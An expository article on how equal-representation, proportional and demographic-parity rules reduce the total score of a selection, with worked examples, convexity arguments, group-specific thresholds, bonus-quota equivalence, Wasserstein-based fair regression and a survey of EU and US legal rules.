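# The utility cost of equal-representation constraints in selection

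## The selection problem and what equal representation requires

An equal-representation constraint gives every group of candidates the same share of the places in a selection. Employers, universities and search platforms face such rules when they draw up shortlists, admit students or choose which images to show. A selector who would otherwise take the highest-scoring candidates may have to pass over some of them to satisfy the rule, which lowers the total score of the selection. This reduction is the utility cost of the constraint. Its size depends on the pool, the scores and the exact wording of the rule.

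### The problem and its two optima

A selector has m candidates and n places, usually far fewer places than candidates. Each candidate i has a utility w_i, a number of zero or more that stands for the value the candidate adds to the selection. The selector wants the n candidates with the largest total utility. Mehrotra and Celis (2021), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, write the problem with a variable x_i for each candidate, equal to 1 if the selector takes that candidate and 0 if not:

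maximise Σ w_i x_i, subject to Σ x_i = n.

Without further constraints, the solution is to select the n candidates with the highest scores. Any other selection replaces someone in the top n with someone below it, and swapping them back cannot lower the total. Mehrotra and Celis use the name Blind for the procedure that selects this unconstrained optimum, which does not use group membership.

A representation rule adds conditions on how many of the n places go to each group. The constrained optimum is the selection with the highest total utility that meets these conditions. If every candidate belongs to exactly one group and the rule fixes each group's number of places, the selector can find the optimum by ranking each group separately and taking the best from each list, which amounts to a separate cut-off score for each group. The search is harder when a rule covers both gender and race,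 because swapping one candidate for another can correct the gender count but upset the race count.

The selector could have chosen the constrained optimum without the rule, so its total score cannot be higher than that of the unconstrained optimum. The utility cost is therefore zero or positive as long as both selections are measured by the same scores, even if those scores are inaccurate.

### Three rules applied to one pool

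Three rules come up repeatedly in this literature, and people often treat them as interchangeable:

- Equal representation gives each of p groups the share 1/p of the places, whatever the group's share of the pool.
- Proportional representation gives each group a share of the places equal to its share of the pool.
- Demographic parity requires every group to have the same selection rate, meaning the same fraction of its candidates selected.

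Suppose 100 candidates apply for 10 places, 80 of them from group A and 20 from group B. The nine best scores in A are 98, 96, 95, 93, 92, 91, 90, 89 and 88. The five best in B are 94, 87, 85, 82 and 78. The ten highest scores belong to nine candidates from A and one from B.

| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
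| None (unconstrained optimum) | 9 | 1 | 11.25% | 5% | 926 |
| Proportional representation | 8 | 2 | 10% | 10% | 925 |
| Demographic parity, applied to this pool | 8 | 2 | 10% | 10% | 925 |
| Equal representation | 5 | 5 | 6.25% | 25% | 900 |

Proportional representation lowers the total here by one point, or about 0.1%, while equal representation lowers it by 26 points, or 2.8%. Equal representation also selects candidates from B at four times the rate of candidates from A, so it violates demographic parity in this pool. Equal representation and demographic parity agree only when the groups are equal in size.

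Demographic parity and proportional representation require the same split in the table, as they always do when the pool and the number of places are both fixed. They can differ when the selector judges candidates one at a time against a pass mark. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide from an open-source software project, defines parity as statistical independence between the decision and group membership over a distribution of candidates. A pass mark that one candidate in ten clears, in both A and B, satisfies that definition, but a particular pool of 80 from A and 20 from B may not produce eight and two. If scores are independent across candidates, exactly two of the twenty from B clear the mark in about 29% of such pools, and none clears it in about 12%. Parity therefore allows a split of nine and one, while proportional representation requires eight and two and equal representation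 requires five and five.

In *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection*, Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues (2020) design university admissions quotas that also hold in expectation, not in every intake. They concede that this is a simplification. When a university has a strict limit on places, admitting one applicant can mean rejecting another, so the decisions are not independent.

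Parity also depends on which pool the selector counts. Fairlearn describes graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men had a higher admission rate than women overall, yet only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women. Women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. A selector can therefore admit men and women at equal rates in every department and still have unequal rates across the university.

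None of the three rules controls who gets the places within a group. Fairlearn quotes a textbook example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but diligently from one and carelessly from the other. The company satisfies parity while building up a poor track record for the second group. The constrained optimum excludes this by definition, since it takes the highest scorers from each group. A real institution under a quota may not do so, and its loss would then be larger than the optimum implies.

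### From no constraint to exact shares

In practice, rules often allow a range. Mehrotra and Celis use a general form in which the number selected from each group ℓ must lie between a lower bound L_ℓ and an upper bound U_ℓ. The rule requires an exact share when both bounds equal n × t_ℓ, where t_ℓ is the group's target share. This target is 1/p for equal representation and the group's size divided by m for proportional representation.

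In the example pool, a floor ("at least five from B") and an exact share ("exactly five from B") lead to the same selection. If B held eight of the ten highest scores, the floor would change nothing, but the exact share would remove three candidates from B. If only four people from B had applied, equal representation would be impossible in a selection of ten.

Percentage targets have to be rounded to whole seats. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2381* (2022), on the boards of listed companies, sets an objective of 40% of non-executive directors, or alternatively 33% of all directors, from the under-represented sex. Few boards can hit those percentages exactly, so the directive requires the number of seats closest to the target without exceeding 49%. Under the 40% objective, a board with ten non-executive seats needs four directors from the under-represented sex, while a board with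 four such seats needs only one, or 25%, because two would be 50%.

To study the range between no rule and an exact rule, Mehrotra and Celis set every lower bound to zero and slide the upper bound with a single parameter α:

U_ℓ = n(1 − α) + nαt_ℓ.

At α = 0 the bound equals n, so one group could fill every place and the constraint has no effect. At α = 1 the bound equals nt_ℓ. The target shares add up to one, so these bounds add up to n, and the selector can fill every place only by giving each group its full target. Upper bounds alone are therefore enough to produce the target shares here.

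In the example pool, with equal representation as the target, the formula gives a limit of 10 − 5α candidates from each group. The unconstrained optimum already meets the limit of nine at α = 0.2, so raising α from 0 to 0.2 does not reduce utility. At α = 0.5 the limit is 7.5, and because candidates come in whole numbers, the selector takes seven from A and three from B. At α = 1 the selector takes five from each group.

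With two groups, a limit on one guarantees places for the other, and each group gets at least the fraction α of its target. This guarantee does not hold with more groups. Suppose there are 100 places and four groups, and the target is equal representation, or 25 places each. Setting α = 0.8 may sound like four-fifths of the way to equal representation, but it limits each group to 40 places, so three groups could fill all 100 and leave the fourth with none. This remains possible as long as the limit is at least 34, so the fourth group is guaranteed a place only when α exceeds 0.88.

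A selector can also penalise disparity instead of setting bounds. Mathioudakis and colleagues maximise expected performance minus λ times the absolute gap in selection rates, where λ is the amount of utility the institution would give up to close the gap by one unit. The institution chooses λ, and the resulting shares depend on the data. Mehrotra and Celis also test a penalty method and note that no fixed setting of it guarantees a particular level of representation, so it is poorly suited to a law or policy that specifies a percentage.

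### Use and legal standing

Mehrotra and Celis consider online recruiting, university admissions and image search, and Mathioudakis and colleagues mention racial quotas in Brazil. The European directive on company boards is in force until the end of 2038. Its deadline was 30 June 2026, and Melis's *Women at the top, two thirds of countries in compliance*, published shortly before then, counted 18 of 27 member states with rules in place. United States policy has moved the other way. In 2023 the Supreme Court held race-conscious admissions at two universities unconstitutional. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) lists as unlawful a minimum number of candidates from particular racial groups on an interview slate, and an internship programme that requires half its participants to come from under-represented racial groups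 or to be female. The guidance is the department's reading of the law, not a court ruling, and it allows for rare exceptions that survive judicial scrutiny. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) rescinded its guidelines on affirmative action by employers on 30 June 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this does not reverse the Supreme Court's *Weber* and *Johnson* decisions, which upheld some voluntary plans. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission is also close to withdrawing the hiring guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, a test based on the ratio of selection rates.

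The European directive is much weaker than the constraint in the selection problem. Companies that miss the objective must choose by comparing candidates, and must give priority to the candidate of the under-represented sex only when two candidates are equally qualified, with exceptions even then. If equally qualified candidates have equal scores, this tie-break does not reduce the selector's utility. The directive's preamble says that companies that follow the required procedure should not face penalties for missing the percentage, although member states may adopt stricter rules. A board could therefore comply fully and remain well short of 40%. Estimates of the utility lost by requiring exact shares do not apply to a law of this type.

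### Whose utility the total measures

Utility in this problem means the selector's objective. Mathioudakis and colleagues define it as the average performance of the students a single university admits. When the number of places is fixed, ranking selections by average or by total gives the same order. For image search, Mehrotra and Celis compute an image's utility from its position in Google's results, so a selection with a high total consists of images that Google placed near the top.

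Neither quantity measures social welfare. The total leaves out the applicants whom the selector turns away and the patients and pupils whom a graduate later serves. It also covers only one institution. A strong applicant who loses a place at one university because of a quota may enrol at another, so the first university's loss may be much larger than the loss to society as a whole. Mathioudakis and colleagues study a leading university where about 95% of the selected applicants enrol, and they do not model where the others go.

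Adding up individual scores also assumes that a candidate is worth the same whoever else is selected. The European directive rests partly on the opposite view. Its preamble states that more diverse boards perform better as teams and make better decisions. If that is true, part of a director's value depends on who else is on the board, and a sum of individual scores will overstate the utility lost to the constraint. The formula cannot be used to test whether diverse boards perform better, because it takes the scores as given.

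## How the loss builds up, one replacement at a time

A replacement swaps a selected candidate from an over-represented group for an unselected candidate from an under-represented group. In the pool of 100 applicants, equal representation required four replacements of group A candidates with group B candidates, which lowered the total score by 26 points. The smallest loss was 1 point, from replacing a candidate who scored 88 with one who scored 87. The other three replacements went from 89 to 85, from 90 to 82 and from 91 to 78, losing 4, 8 and 13 points. Proportional representation required only the 1-point replacement, so making four replacements lost 26 times as many points as making one. As a quota requires more replacements, each one lowers the total by at least as much as the one before, and usually by more.

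### Each group has its own threshold

The replacements follow a fixed order because the constrained optimum always contains the highest-scoring candidates from each group. Suppose a selection satisfies the rule but includes a candidate from A with 80 points and leaves out another from A with 85. Swapping the two raises the total by 5 and doesn't change the number of places A holds, so the rule still holds and the original selection was not the optimum. In the optimum, no selected candidate scores below an unselected candidate from the same group, so each group has a threshold. The thresholds usually differ because the rule sets how many people are selected from each group.

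Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove a version of this result for judges who decide which defendants to detain before trial. Detention plays the part of selection here, so being selected is a burden. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. A decision rule d gives each defendant a probability of detention, and its utility is

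u(d, c) = E[d(X)(p − c)],

where X stands for the defendant's observable characteristics. Detaining someone adds to the utility exactly when p is greater than c, so the unconstrained optimum applies the single threshold c to everyone. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that under demographic parity the best rule has a separate threshold for each group. Whatever common detention rate the judges choose, the utility is highest when they detain the riskiest members of each group. The judge in this model can choose how many people to detain, whereas a selector with n places cannot. Proposition 3.3 in the same paper closes this gap. Each value of c corresponds to one detention rate, so fixing the rate in advance leads to the same set of optimal rules.

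The theorem assumes that scores vary continuously. Real scores often come in whole points, so several candidates may tie at the threshold when there is room for only some of them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, allow a lottery among the candidates at that score. They prove that if utility rises with the score, an institution can replace any selection policy with a threshold policy that keeps each group's selection rate the same, without losing utility.

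A method can achieve parity and still waste utility if it disturbs the order within a group. One well-known method converts each person's score into a percentile within their own group and then applies a single cut-off to the percentiles, so it treats someone at the 90th percentile of one group like someone at the 90th percentile of the other. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that this is optimal only if the method converts the final risk scores. If it converts the attributes used to calculate the score instead, the people above the cut-off may no longer be the top members of their group.

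Many rules narrow the difference in selection rates without removing it. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, cover these cases by searching all possible decision rules for the frontier, the set of rules that no other rule beats on both utility and fairness. Their proof also works by exchange, starting from a rule that does not follow a threshold and shifting some probability of selection from weaker to stronger members of the same group, which raises utility without changing the fairness measure. When fairness means equal selection rates, every rule on the frontier selects from the top of each group, at any level of partial parity. They also evaluated about four million combinations of thresholds in a synthetic population of two groups, and the frontier contained only rules of this type.

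The result depends on the quota counting every selected member of a group equally, whatever their score, so that an exchange within the group doesn't affect compliance. Some fairness measures instead compare how much each group benefits from the decisions, and the benefit can depend on whether the person later succeeds. An exchange within the group then changes the measure. Wilms and Heitz show that in that case the best rule may select the people below a threshold and reject those above it.

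Hiring has a similar exception. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh, 2025) studies an employer who pays to interview candidates one at a time and can stop at any point. Requiring parity in hires doesn't change the order in which the employer considers candidates within each group, but requiring parity in interviews can. The employer may also meet an interview requirement by giving token interviews to weak candidates who are cheap to assess.

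If a rule covers both gender and race, the exchange argument applies to each combination of the two. Swapping one Black woman for another changes neither count, so the selector does best by choosing the best candidates within each combination. The selector still has to work out how many places to give each combination.

### Why the costs never fall

Let the scores in group A, from highest to lowest, be a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and those in group B be b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. The unconstrained optimum contains the top s candidates from A and the top r from B. A rule then requires A to give up k places to B. Since both groups keep their best candidates, the selector removes people from A starting with the lowest scorer and adds people from B starting with the highest scorer not yet selected. The cost of the j-th replacement is

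c_j = a_(s+1−j) − b_(r+j).

The first cost, c₁, cannot be negative, because the candidate who leaves was among the n highest scorers and the one who enters was not. Each further replacement removes someone from A with at least as high a score as the person removed before, and adds someone from B with at most the score of the person added before. Both changes push the cost up or leave it the same:

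c_(j+1) − c_j = (a_(s−j) − a_(s+1−j)) + (b_(r+j) − b_(r+j+1)) ≥ 0.

The total loss after k replacements is L(k) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k, where cᵢ is the loss from the i-th replacement. Each replacement adds at least as much loss as the one before, so the total is convex in k. If the relevant scores are equally spaced, these losses rise in equal steps and the total grows roughly with the square of k.

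The total loss does not depend on how the candidates are paired, because it is always the sum of the removed candidates' scores minus the sum of their replacements' scores. The loss can therefore also be expressed as a Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one set of scores must move to match another. The order of replacements does matter for the marginal loss, which is the extra loss from requiring one more replacement.

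With more than two groups, it is easier to work with the total score of each group's best candidates. Let T_g(n_g) be the sum of the top n_g scores in group g. Each additional place adds a score no higher than the previous one, so the increases in T_g never grow. The constrained total is the sum of T_g(n_g) over all groups, so the loss is jointly convex in the numbers of places. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use this reasoning for a large population. As the detention rate rises, the additional people detained are less and less risky, so the gain from detaining each one falls. Liu and colleagues prove the same for lending and show that when a bank slightly raises its lending rate in a group, the slope of its utility is the value of lending to the person at that group's threshold.

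Because the loss is convex, the last places a quota requires add the most to it. In the pool of 100 applicants, the loss is 5 points with a floor of three places for group B, 13 with a floor of four and 26 with a floor of five. Lowering the floor from five places to four would halve the loss, while lowering it from three to two would reduce the loss by only 4 points.

### Six places, three for each group

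In this example, two groups of six candidates compete for six places, with three places reserved for each group. Group A scores 95, 90, 86, 80, 74 and 70. Group B scores 88, 78, 71, 65, 60 and 52. Raising or lowering every score in B by the same amount changes the gap between the groups but not the order within either.

| Points added to B's scores | Places for A and B without the rule | Unconstrained total | Constrained total | Replacements (score out → score in) | Loss |
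|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 3 and 3 | 538 | 538 | none | 0 |
| 0 | 4 and 2 | 517 | 508 | 80 → 71 | 9 |
| −10 | 5 and 1 | 503 | 478 | 74 → 68, 80 → 61 | 25 |
| −20 | 6 and 0 | 495 | 448 | 70 → 68, 74 → 58, 80 → 51 | 47 |

Between the second row and the last, the number of replacements triples and the loss grows more than fivefold. The average loss per replacement rises from 9 points to 12.5 and then to 15.7. In the last row, the first replacement accounts for 2 points of the loss and the third for 29. A replacement loses little when both candidates are close to the cut-off of the unconstrained selection, because the selector was nearly indifferent between them.

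Each 10-point reduction in B's scores also adds more to the loss than the one before it: 9, then 16, then 22. The number of replacements determines these increments. When every score in B falls by one point, the constrained total falls by three points, because the selection includes three members of B. The unconstrained total falls by only one point for each member of B it includes. The loss therefore grows by the difference for each one-point fall, and that difference is the number of replacements.

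The selector needs one replacement until B's scores have fallen 4 points from their original values, and two until they have fallen 18. The first 10 points of reduction therefore add 4 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 16 to the loss, and the next 10 add 8 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 22. Once A holds all six places in the unconstrained selection, the rule cannot require more than three replacements, so every further point taken off B's scores adds three points to the loss.

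### The gap between thresholds is the price of a place

In the last row of the table, the third replacement exchanged an 80 for a 51. Relaxing the rule to allow A one more place would save those 29 points. Tightening it to require a fourth place for B would exchange an 86 for a 45, losing another 41 points. The marginal loss from the constraint therefore depends on whether the selector relaxes the rule or tightens it.

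The selector could also enforce the rule by adding a fixed bonus to every score in B and then taking the six highest scores overall. In this example, any bonus between 29 and 41 points produces three places for each group. With a smaller bonus, the 80 from A beats the 51 from B, and with a larger one, the 45 from B beats the 86 from A. A large pool has candidates at nearly every score, so the range shrinks to a single number. The bonus, the marginal cost of a replacement and the gap between the two thresholds are then all equal.

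If a university admits a fraction θ of its applicants, equalising selection rates means admitting the top θ of each group. Mathioudakis and colleagues prove that the bonus this requires for the disadvantaged group is the gap between the two groups' cut-off scores, which are the scores of the last applicant admitted from each group. They also prove that every bonus admits exactly the same people as some quota, and vice versa.

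In their data, about 3,500 people applied for a sought-after engineering degree in Chile in 2017, and the top applicant had an admission score of about 833 points. With the penalty on disparity set at λ = 100, the best bonus was 30 points for applicants from families below the median income, 35 for those from the disadvantaged school type and 9.4 for women. The bonus for women was smaller because men and women had more similar scores. The bonuses are in admission points, but the university's utility is its students' first-year performance, so the marginal loss of utility is the bonus multiplied by the increase in expected performance per point.

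The bonus also appears in the standard mathematics of constrained optimisation, where a multiplier λ measures the utility lost, per unit, when the constraint is tightened slightly. This λ differs from the penalty on disparity. Aminian and colleagues require the employer to hire equal numbers from two groups on average. The optimal policy adds λ to the value of every candidate in one group and subtracts λ from the value of every candidate in the other, so the correction between the groups is 2λ. It is twice λ because λ applies to each unit of difference between the two groups' numbers, and a single replacement changes that difference by two. *Affirmative Action in Winner-Take-All Markets* (Fryer and Loury, 2005) reaches a correction of the same form in a model of contests between pairs of competitors, where the disadvantaged group receives a constant handicap.

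A bonus and a quota that select the same people from one pool can have different effects on the next. In the six-place example with the original scores, a 10-point bonus gives each group three places. If B's scores are 10 points lower the following year and the bonus stays the same, B gets two places. The selector replaces a candidate scoring 74 with one scoring 68 and loses 6 points. A quota of three would also require replacing a candidate scoring 80 with one scoring 61, which would raise the total loss to 25 points. The bonus limits the loss on any one place to 10 points, but the quota sets no limit because it guarantees the number of places.

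The calculation is slightly different when an institution can also choose how many people to select. Liu and colleagues consider a bank that can make any number of loans but must lend to the same proportion of each group. Without the rule, the bank would lend in both groups down to the point where a loan breaks even. With the rule, it sets different thresholds for the two groups to give them the same lending rate. It chooses the rate at which the expected profit on the last borrower in one group offsets the expected loss on the last borrower in the other, weighted by group size.

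### Large pools

In a large pool, the first replacement barely reduces utility, because both groups have candidates just above and just below the common threshold. The total loss then depends on how quickly the two groups' thresholds move apart as replacements continue.

Let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of the pool, and let f_A and f_B be the densities of their scores at the common threshold. Density here means the fraction of a group's members per point of score, so a narrow band of width h at the threshold contains about p_A f_A h of the pool in group A and p_B f_B h in group B. Let Δ be the number of places that change hands, as a fraction of the whole pool. After the selector has moved a fraction x, the threshold for A has risen by about x/(p_A f_A) and the threshold for B has fallen by about x/(p_B f_B). The gap between them, which is the cost of the next replacement, is

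x (1/(p_A f_A) + 1/(p_B f_B)).

Adding up this cost from x = 0 to x = Δ gives the area of a triangle:

loss ≈ ½ Δ² (1/(p_A f_A) + 1/(p_B f_B)).

This is the loss per member of the pool. Dividing it by the fraction selected gives the loss per selected person. Doubling the number of places that move from one group to the other quadruples the loss, as long as the densities stay about the same. The terms in brackets are large when a group has few members near the threshold, either because the group is small or because its scores are mostly below it. The selector then has to go far down the group's list to find enough people.

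Normal distributions provide a check because their exact loss is easy to compute. Suppose two groups are equal in size, each with a standard deviation of 1, their means are d apart, and the selector takes 10% of the pool. Equal representation and demographic parity then both require selecting the top 10% of each group.

| Distance between means (d) | Group A's share of places without the rule | Share of places that change hands | Exact loss per selected person | Loss from the approximation |
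|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60.8% | 10.8% | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 71.0% | 21.0% | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 86.9% | 36.9% | 0.201 | 0.277 |

The losses are in standard deviations, so on a test with a standard deviation of 100 points, the average selected person would score about 1 point lower at d = 0.25 and 20 points lower at d = 1. Doubling d nearly doubles the number of replacements and about doubles the average loss from each one, so the overall loss rises almost fourfold.

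The approximation is within 2% of the exact loss at d = 0.25, about 7% too high at d = 0.5, and more than a third too high at d = 1. It holds the density of B's members fixed at its value at the common threshold, but that density rises as the selector moves towards the middle of B's distribution. At d = 1, it is almost three times as high at B's final threshold. The approximation puts the final thresholds 1.5 standard deviations apart in this case, while the true gap is exactly 1, the distance between the means. If the final gap is known, a better estimate of the loss is half that gap multiplied by the share of places that change hands. At d = 1 this gives 0.184, about 8% too low.

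For very large d, the loss grows linearly with d, as it did with six places. Group A would take every place without the rule, so the rule moves half of the places to the other group, and each further standard deviation between the means adds 0.5 to the loss per selected person.

Equal representation can reduce utility even when the groups have identical score distributions. Suppose both groups have the same normal distribution, but B makes up only a fifth of the pool, and 10% of the pool is selected as before. The unconstrained optimum gives B a fifth of the places, so proportional representation causes no loss. Equal representation gives B half the places, so 30% of all places must move from A to B. The selector takes the top 25% of B and the top 6.25% of A, with thresholds at 0.67 and 1.53 standard deviations above the mean. The loss is 0.14 per selected person, about two and a half times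 the loss for equal-sized groups whose means are half a standard deviation apart.

In both settings, the loss per selected person equals the share of selected people who are replaced times the average score difference between them and their replacements. This is 30% times 0.45 when the groups differ in size but have identical score distributions, and 37% times 0.55 when they are equal in size but their average scores are one standard deviation apart. The gap between the groups' average scores affects the loss only through these two quantities, and both can be above zero even when the averages are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulate two populations with the same average risk, one of which has more people at very high risk. Applying a single threshold would still mean detaining a larger share of that population, so parity would require replacements.

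## The loss as a distance between groups, and its worst cases

A selector only decides who gets a place, but an employer setting salaries or a bank setting credit limits must give every person a number. Demographic parity then requires these numbers to have the same distribution in every group, so that any cut-off later applied to them would select the same share of each group. Measured in squared error, the resulting loss equals a squared distance between the groups' distributions, multiplied by a factor that depends on the groups' sizes. This formula explains why partial parity can cause little loss, but using it to estimate the loss from a quota can give a badly wrong answer.

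### Parity for predictions

A quantile function lists a group's scores by rank. Q(0.5) is the group's median, and Q(0.9) is the score that 90% of its members do not exceed. To compare two groups, take the gap between their scores at each rank, square it, average the squares over all ranks and take the square root. The result is the Wasserstein-2 distance W:

W² = ∫₀¹ (Q₁(u) − Q₂(u))² du.

If every score in one group is 10 points above the score at the same rank in the other, W is 10. Groups with equal averages can still have a positive W if one has a wider spread. For two normal distributions, W² is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

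In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) look for the predictions that satisfy parity and are closest to the most accurate ones available. They prove that these parity-satisfying predictions follow the Wasserstein barycenter of the groups' distributions, which is the distribution with the smallest weighted average squared distance from them. The result assumes that the predictor can use group membership and that scores vary continuously.

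With two groups, the cost takes only a few lines to derive. Let r₁ and r₂ be the groups' shares of the population. Parity means that both groups end up with the same quantile function q. The cheapest way to give a group a new set of scores is to keep its members in their original order, so a person at rank u in group 1 moves from Q₁(u) to q(u). The cost at that rank is

r₁(Q₁ − q)² + r₂(Q₂ − q)².

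This is smallest when q is the weighted average r₁Q₁ + r₂Q₂. Group 1 then moves by r₂ times the gap and group 2 by r₁ times the gap, so the cost becomes

r₁r₂²(Q₁ − Q₂)² + r₂r₁²(Q₁ − Q₂)² = r₁r₂(Q₁ − Q₂)².

Averaging over all ranks gives a total cost of r₁r₂W².

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the result with salaries. Suppose group 1 makes up a quarter of a workforce and has a median salary of 40,000, and group 2 has a median of 48,000. The fair salary at the median is 46,000 for both groups. With salaries in thousands, the loss at this rank is 0.25 × 36 + 0.75 × 4 = 12, which equals 0.25 × 0.75 × 64. Average pay does not change, because three people lose 2,000 for each person who gains 6,000.

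Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, show that the smallest squared error under parity equals the error that would remain even without a fairness rule, because the available information does not fully determine the outcome, plus the error that parity adds.

A dataset used by Chzhen and colleagues allows a rough check of the formula. It covers 1,994 communities in the United States, divided into two groups of nearly equal size by the percentage of Black residents. The average rate of violent crime, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.35 in one group and 0.13 in the other. W is at least as large as the difference between these averages, so parity should add at least 0.25 × 0.22², or about 0.012, to the mean squared error. With random forests, a standard prediction method, the error rose by 0.013, from 0.020 to 0.033. With two less accurate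 methods, it rose by 0.010 and 0.008. The formula assumes the best possible predictions and exact parity, and none of the three methods fully achieved either. With random forests, the largest gap in selection rates that any single cut-off could produce fell from 45 percentage points to 8. Across all five datasets in the study, the error with random forests rose by 14% to 65%.

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves a lower bound that also covers predictors without access to group membership. If predictions satisfy parity, the root-mean-square errors in the two groups must add up to at least W, measured here between the groups' actual outcomes. Parity gives both groups the same distribution of predictions, and the distance from a group's outcomes to that distribution cannot exceed that group's prediction error. By the triangle inequality, the two groups' distances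 to the shared distribution must add up to at least W.

The barycenter reaches this bound when the outcomes contain no noise, because the errors are r₂W in group 1 and r₁W in group 2. If group 1 makes up a tenth of the population, its members have an error of 0.9W and the majority only 0.1W. An average over the whole population would hide most of this difference, so Zhao suggests giving both groups equal weight when measuring accuracy.

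### The price of partial parity

Many institutions would accept a smaller gap instead of none. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, allow the groups' distributions to remain up to a distance ε apart. They split the average squared change in the predictions into two terms:

‖Q̄* − Q̄‖² + r₁r₂‖Δ* − Δ‖².

Here Q̄ is the weighted average of the two quantile functions, Δ is the gap between them, an asterisk marks the original values, and ‖·‖² is the average square over all ranks. Changing the weighted average would add to the first term without bringing the groups closer, so the best predictor leaves it alone. It then only has to shrink the gap from W to ε, which costs

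r₁r₂(W − ε)².

Removing half of the disparity therefore causes a quarter of the utility loss that removing all of it would cause. Removing the first tenth causes 1% of that loss, and removing the last tenth causes 19%.

The best adjustment depends on how the rule measures distance. Wang and colleagues solve the two-group problem for limits on the root-mean-square gap, the average gap and the largest gap. Suppose the gap between the groups is 1, 3, 5 and 11 points in the four quarters of the ranking, from bottom to top, and a rule requires the institution to halve the distance.

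| What the rule limits | Best adjustment | Gaps afterwards | Share of the full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square gap (W₂) | Shrinkage: multiply every gap by the same factor | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 5.5 | 25% |
| Average gap (W₁) | Soft-thresholding: subtract the same amount from every gap, stopping at zero | 0, 0, 2, 8 | 18% |
| Largest gap (W∞) | Clipping: cap every gap at the limit | 1, 3, 5, 5.5 | 19% |

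Halving every gap would halve all three distances, so the smallest utility loss needed to halve any one of them is at most a quarter of the loss from exact parity. However, the adjustments affect different people. Soft-thresholding produces exact parity in the lower half of this ranking and leaves an 8-point gap at the top, while clipping affects only the highest-ranked quarter.

An institution can also penalize disparity instead of limiting it. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, find that a penalty on the squared Wasserstein distance changes nearly everyone's prediction a little. A penalty on total variation, which measures how many people's predictions differ between the groups but not by how much, produces full parity for some people and no change for others. When the predictor can use group membership, it matches people across the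 groups and gives a pair the same prediction if r₁r₂ times their squared gap is less than the penalty. It leaves more distant pairs unchanged, much as a selector under a mild quota makes only the replacements that lose the least utility.

Wang and colleagues tested their method in simulations with two equal groups. Halving the permitted distance removed almost half of the gap in new data and raised error by about a quarter as much as exact parity did, as the formula predicts.

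They also predicted the logarithm of income for White and non-White adults in California, using 207,019 census survey records from 2018. Full parity reduced R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, by 0.0078 from 0.5817. Keeping 48% of the original distance between the groups recovered about 61% of this loss, while the formula predicts 73%. Part of the shortfall arises because the procedure rebuilds each prediction from an estimated rank. Even with 97% of the distance kept, R² was 0.0008 below its original value, although the formula predicts almost no loss.

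### From predictions to places

A selector with a fixed number of places does not need the groups to match at every rank. Suppose two groups of 100 candidates compete for 20 places. In each group, ten candidates have scores from 90 to 99, one at each score. The other ninety all score 80 in group A and 20 in group B. The top 20 contains ten candidates from each group, so demographic parity causes no loss of utility. Yet W is about 57 points, and a fair predictor would have to lower the 80s in A and raise the 20s in B to 50.

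Differences well above the cut-off do not affect the loss either. If the best candidates in A gained another 50 points each, they would keep their places with or without the rule. Total utility would rise while the loss stayed the same, so the loss would be a smaller percentage of the total.

When a quota does require replacements, the loss depends only on the candidates who score between the common threshold and their own group's new one. If the selector chooses a tenth of the pool from the two normal distributions with means one standard deviation apart, demographic parity changes the outcome for about 7% of the pool. A fair predictor would change everyone's score by half a standard deviation.

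In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) study predictions that must satisfy parity only at chosen scores or ranks. They argue that full parity can distort predictions in parts of the range that have little to do with the fairness concern. Audits of lenders, for example, often compare approval rates at the actual cut-off. With a single cut-off, their solution either leaves a prediction unchanged or moves it just far enough to cross the cut-off. The loss then comes entirely from the people whose predictions cross, as it does in selection.

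Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that the trade-off is also convex for yes-or-no decisions, so removing half the disparity causes at most half the full loss. The rule that it causes a quarter of the loss does not carry over exactly. In the pool of 100 applicants, the first two of the four replacements accounted for 5 of the 26 points lost, or 19%. If every candidate in A scored 80 and every candidate in B scored 50, each replacement would lose 30 points, and half the replacements would cause exactly half the total loss.

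If a rule requires k replacements and D is the largest score difference between a removed candidate and an added one, the loss is at most kD, whatever the score distributions. For the four replacements in the pool of 100, this gives 4 × 13 = 52 points, twice the actual loss. The bound is exact when scores don't vary among the removed candidates or among the added ones.

For demographic parity, the number of replacements follows from the selection rates. Let r₁ and r₂ now be the shares of A and B in the pool, and suppose the unconstrained optimum selects a fraction s₁ of A and a smaller fraction s₂ of B. The overall selection rate is r₁s₁ + r₂s₂, so the share of the pool that has to give up a place is

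r₁(s₁ − r₁s₁ − r₂s₂) = r₁r₂(s₁ − s₂).

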